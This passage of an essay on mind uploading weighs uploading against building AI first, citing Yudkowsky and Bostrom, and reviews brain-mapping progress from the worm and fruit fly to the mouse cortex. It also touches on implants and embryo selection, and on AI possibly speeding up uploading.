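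"The seed AI is designed to tolerate change. We are not", he wrote. He considered a person dead if none of their thoughts, feelings or original motives remained at the end. This was partly an argument for building an AI first. Few people would now trust an AI to tolerate change as well as he hoped, but the doubt about humans remains, and competition makes it worse. A careful upload would change one thing at a time and stop to check the result, so a rival who skipped the checks would get ahead. In the extreme case, Bostrom's outsourcers keep up by replacing everything that made them people.

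Uploading is also much further from working than AI is. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of that mouse sample. Late in 2025, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons, but they used a generic model rather than a copy of a particular mouse's brain.

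A wiring diagram isn't enough to run a brain either, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how the connections change with experience. In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons, and they still cannot fully reproduce the worm's behavior from it.

Other kinds of enhancement are closer to practical use but more modest. Brain implants let some paralyzed people type or move a cursor by thinking, but this restores an ability and doesn't raise intelligence. Choosing or editing embryos might raise intelligence somewhat, but the children would take about twenty years to grow up. If AI capability kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about a hundred-million-fold in that time.

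AI could shorten the wait for uploading. It already helps trace neurons through brain scans, and a Power might solve the remaining problems quickly. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that den Otter let an AI handle the upgrade instead of attempting it himself. People could then become Powers, but only once other Powers existed and were willing to help.
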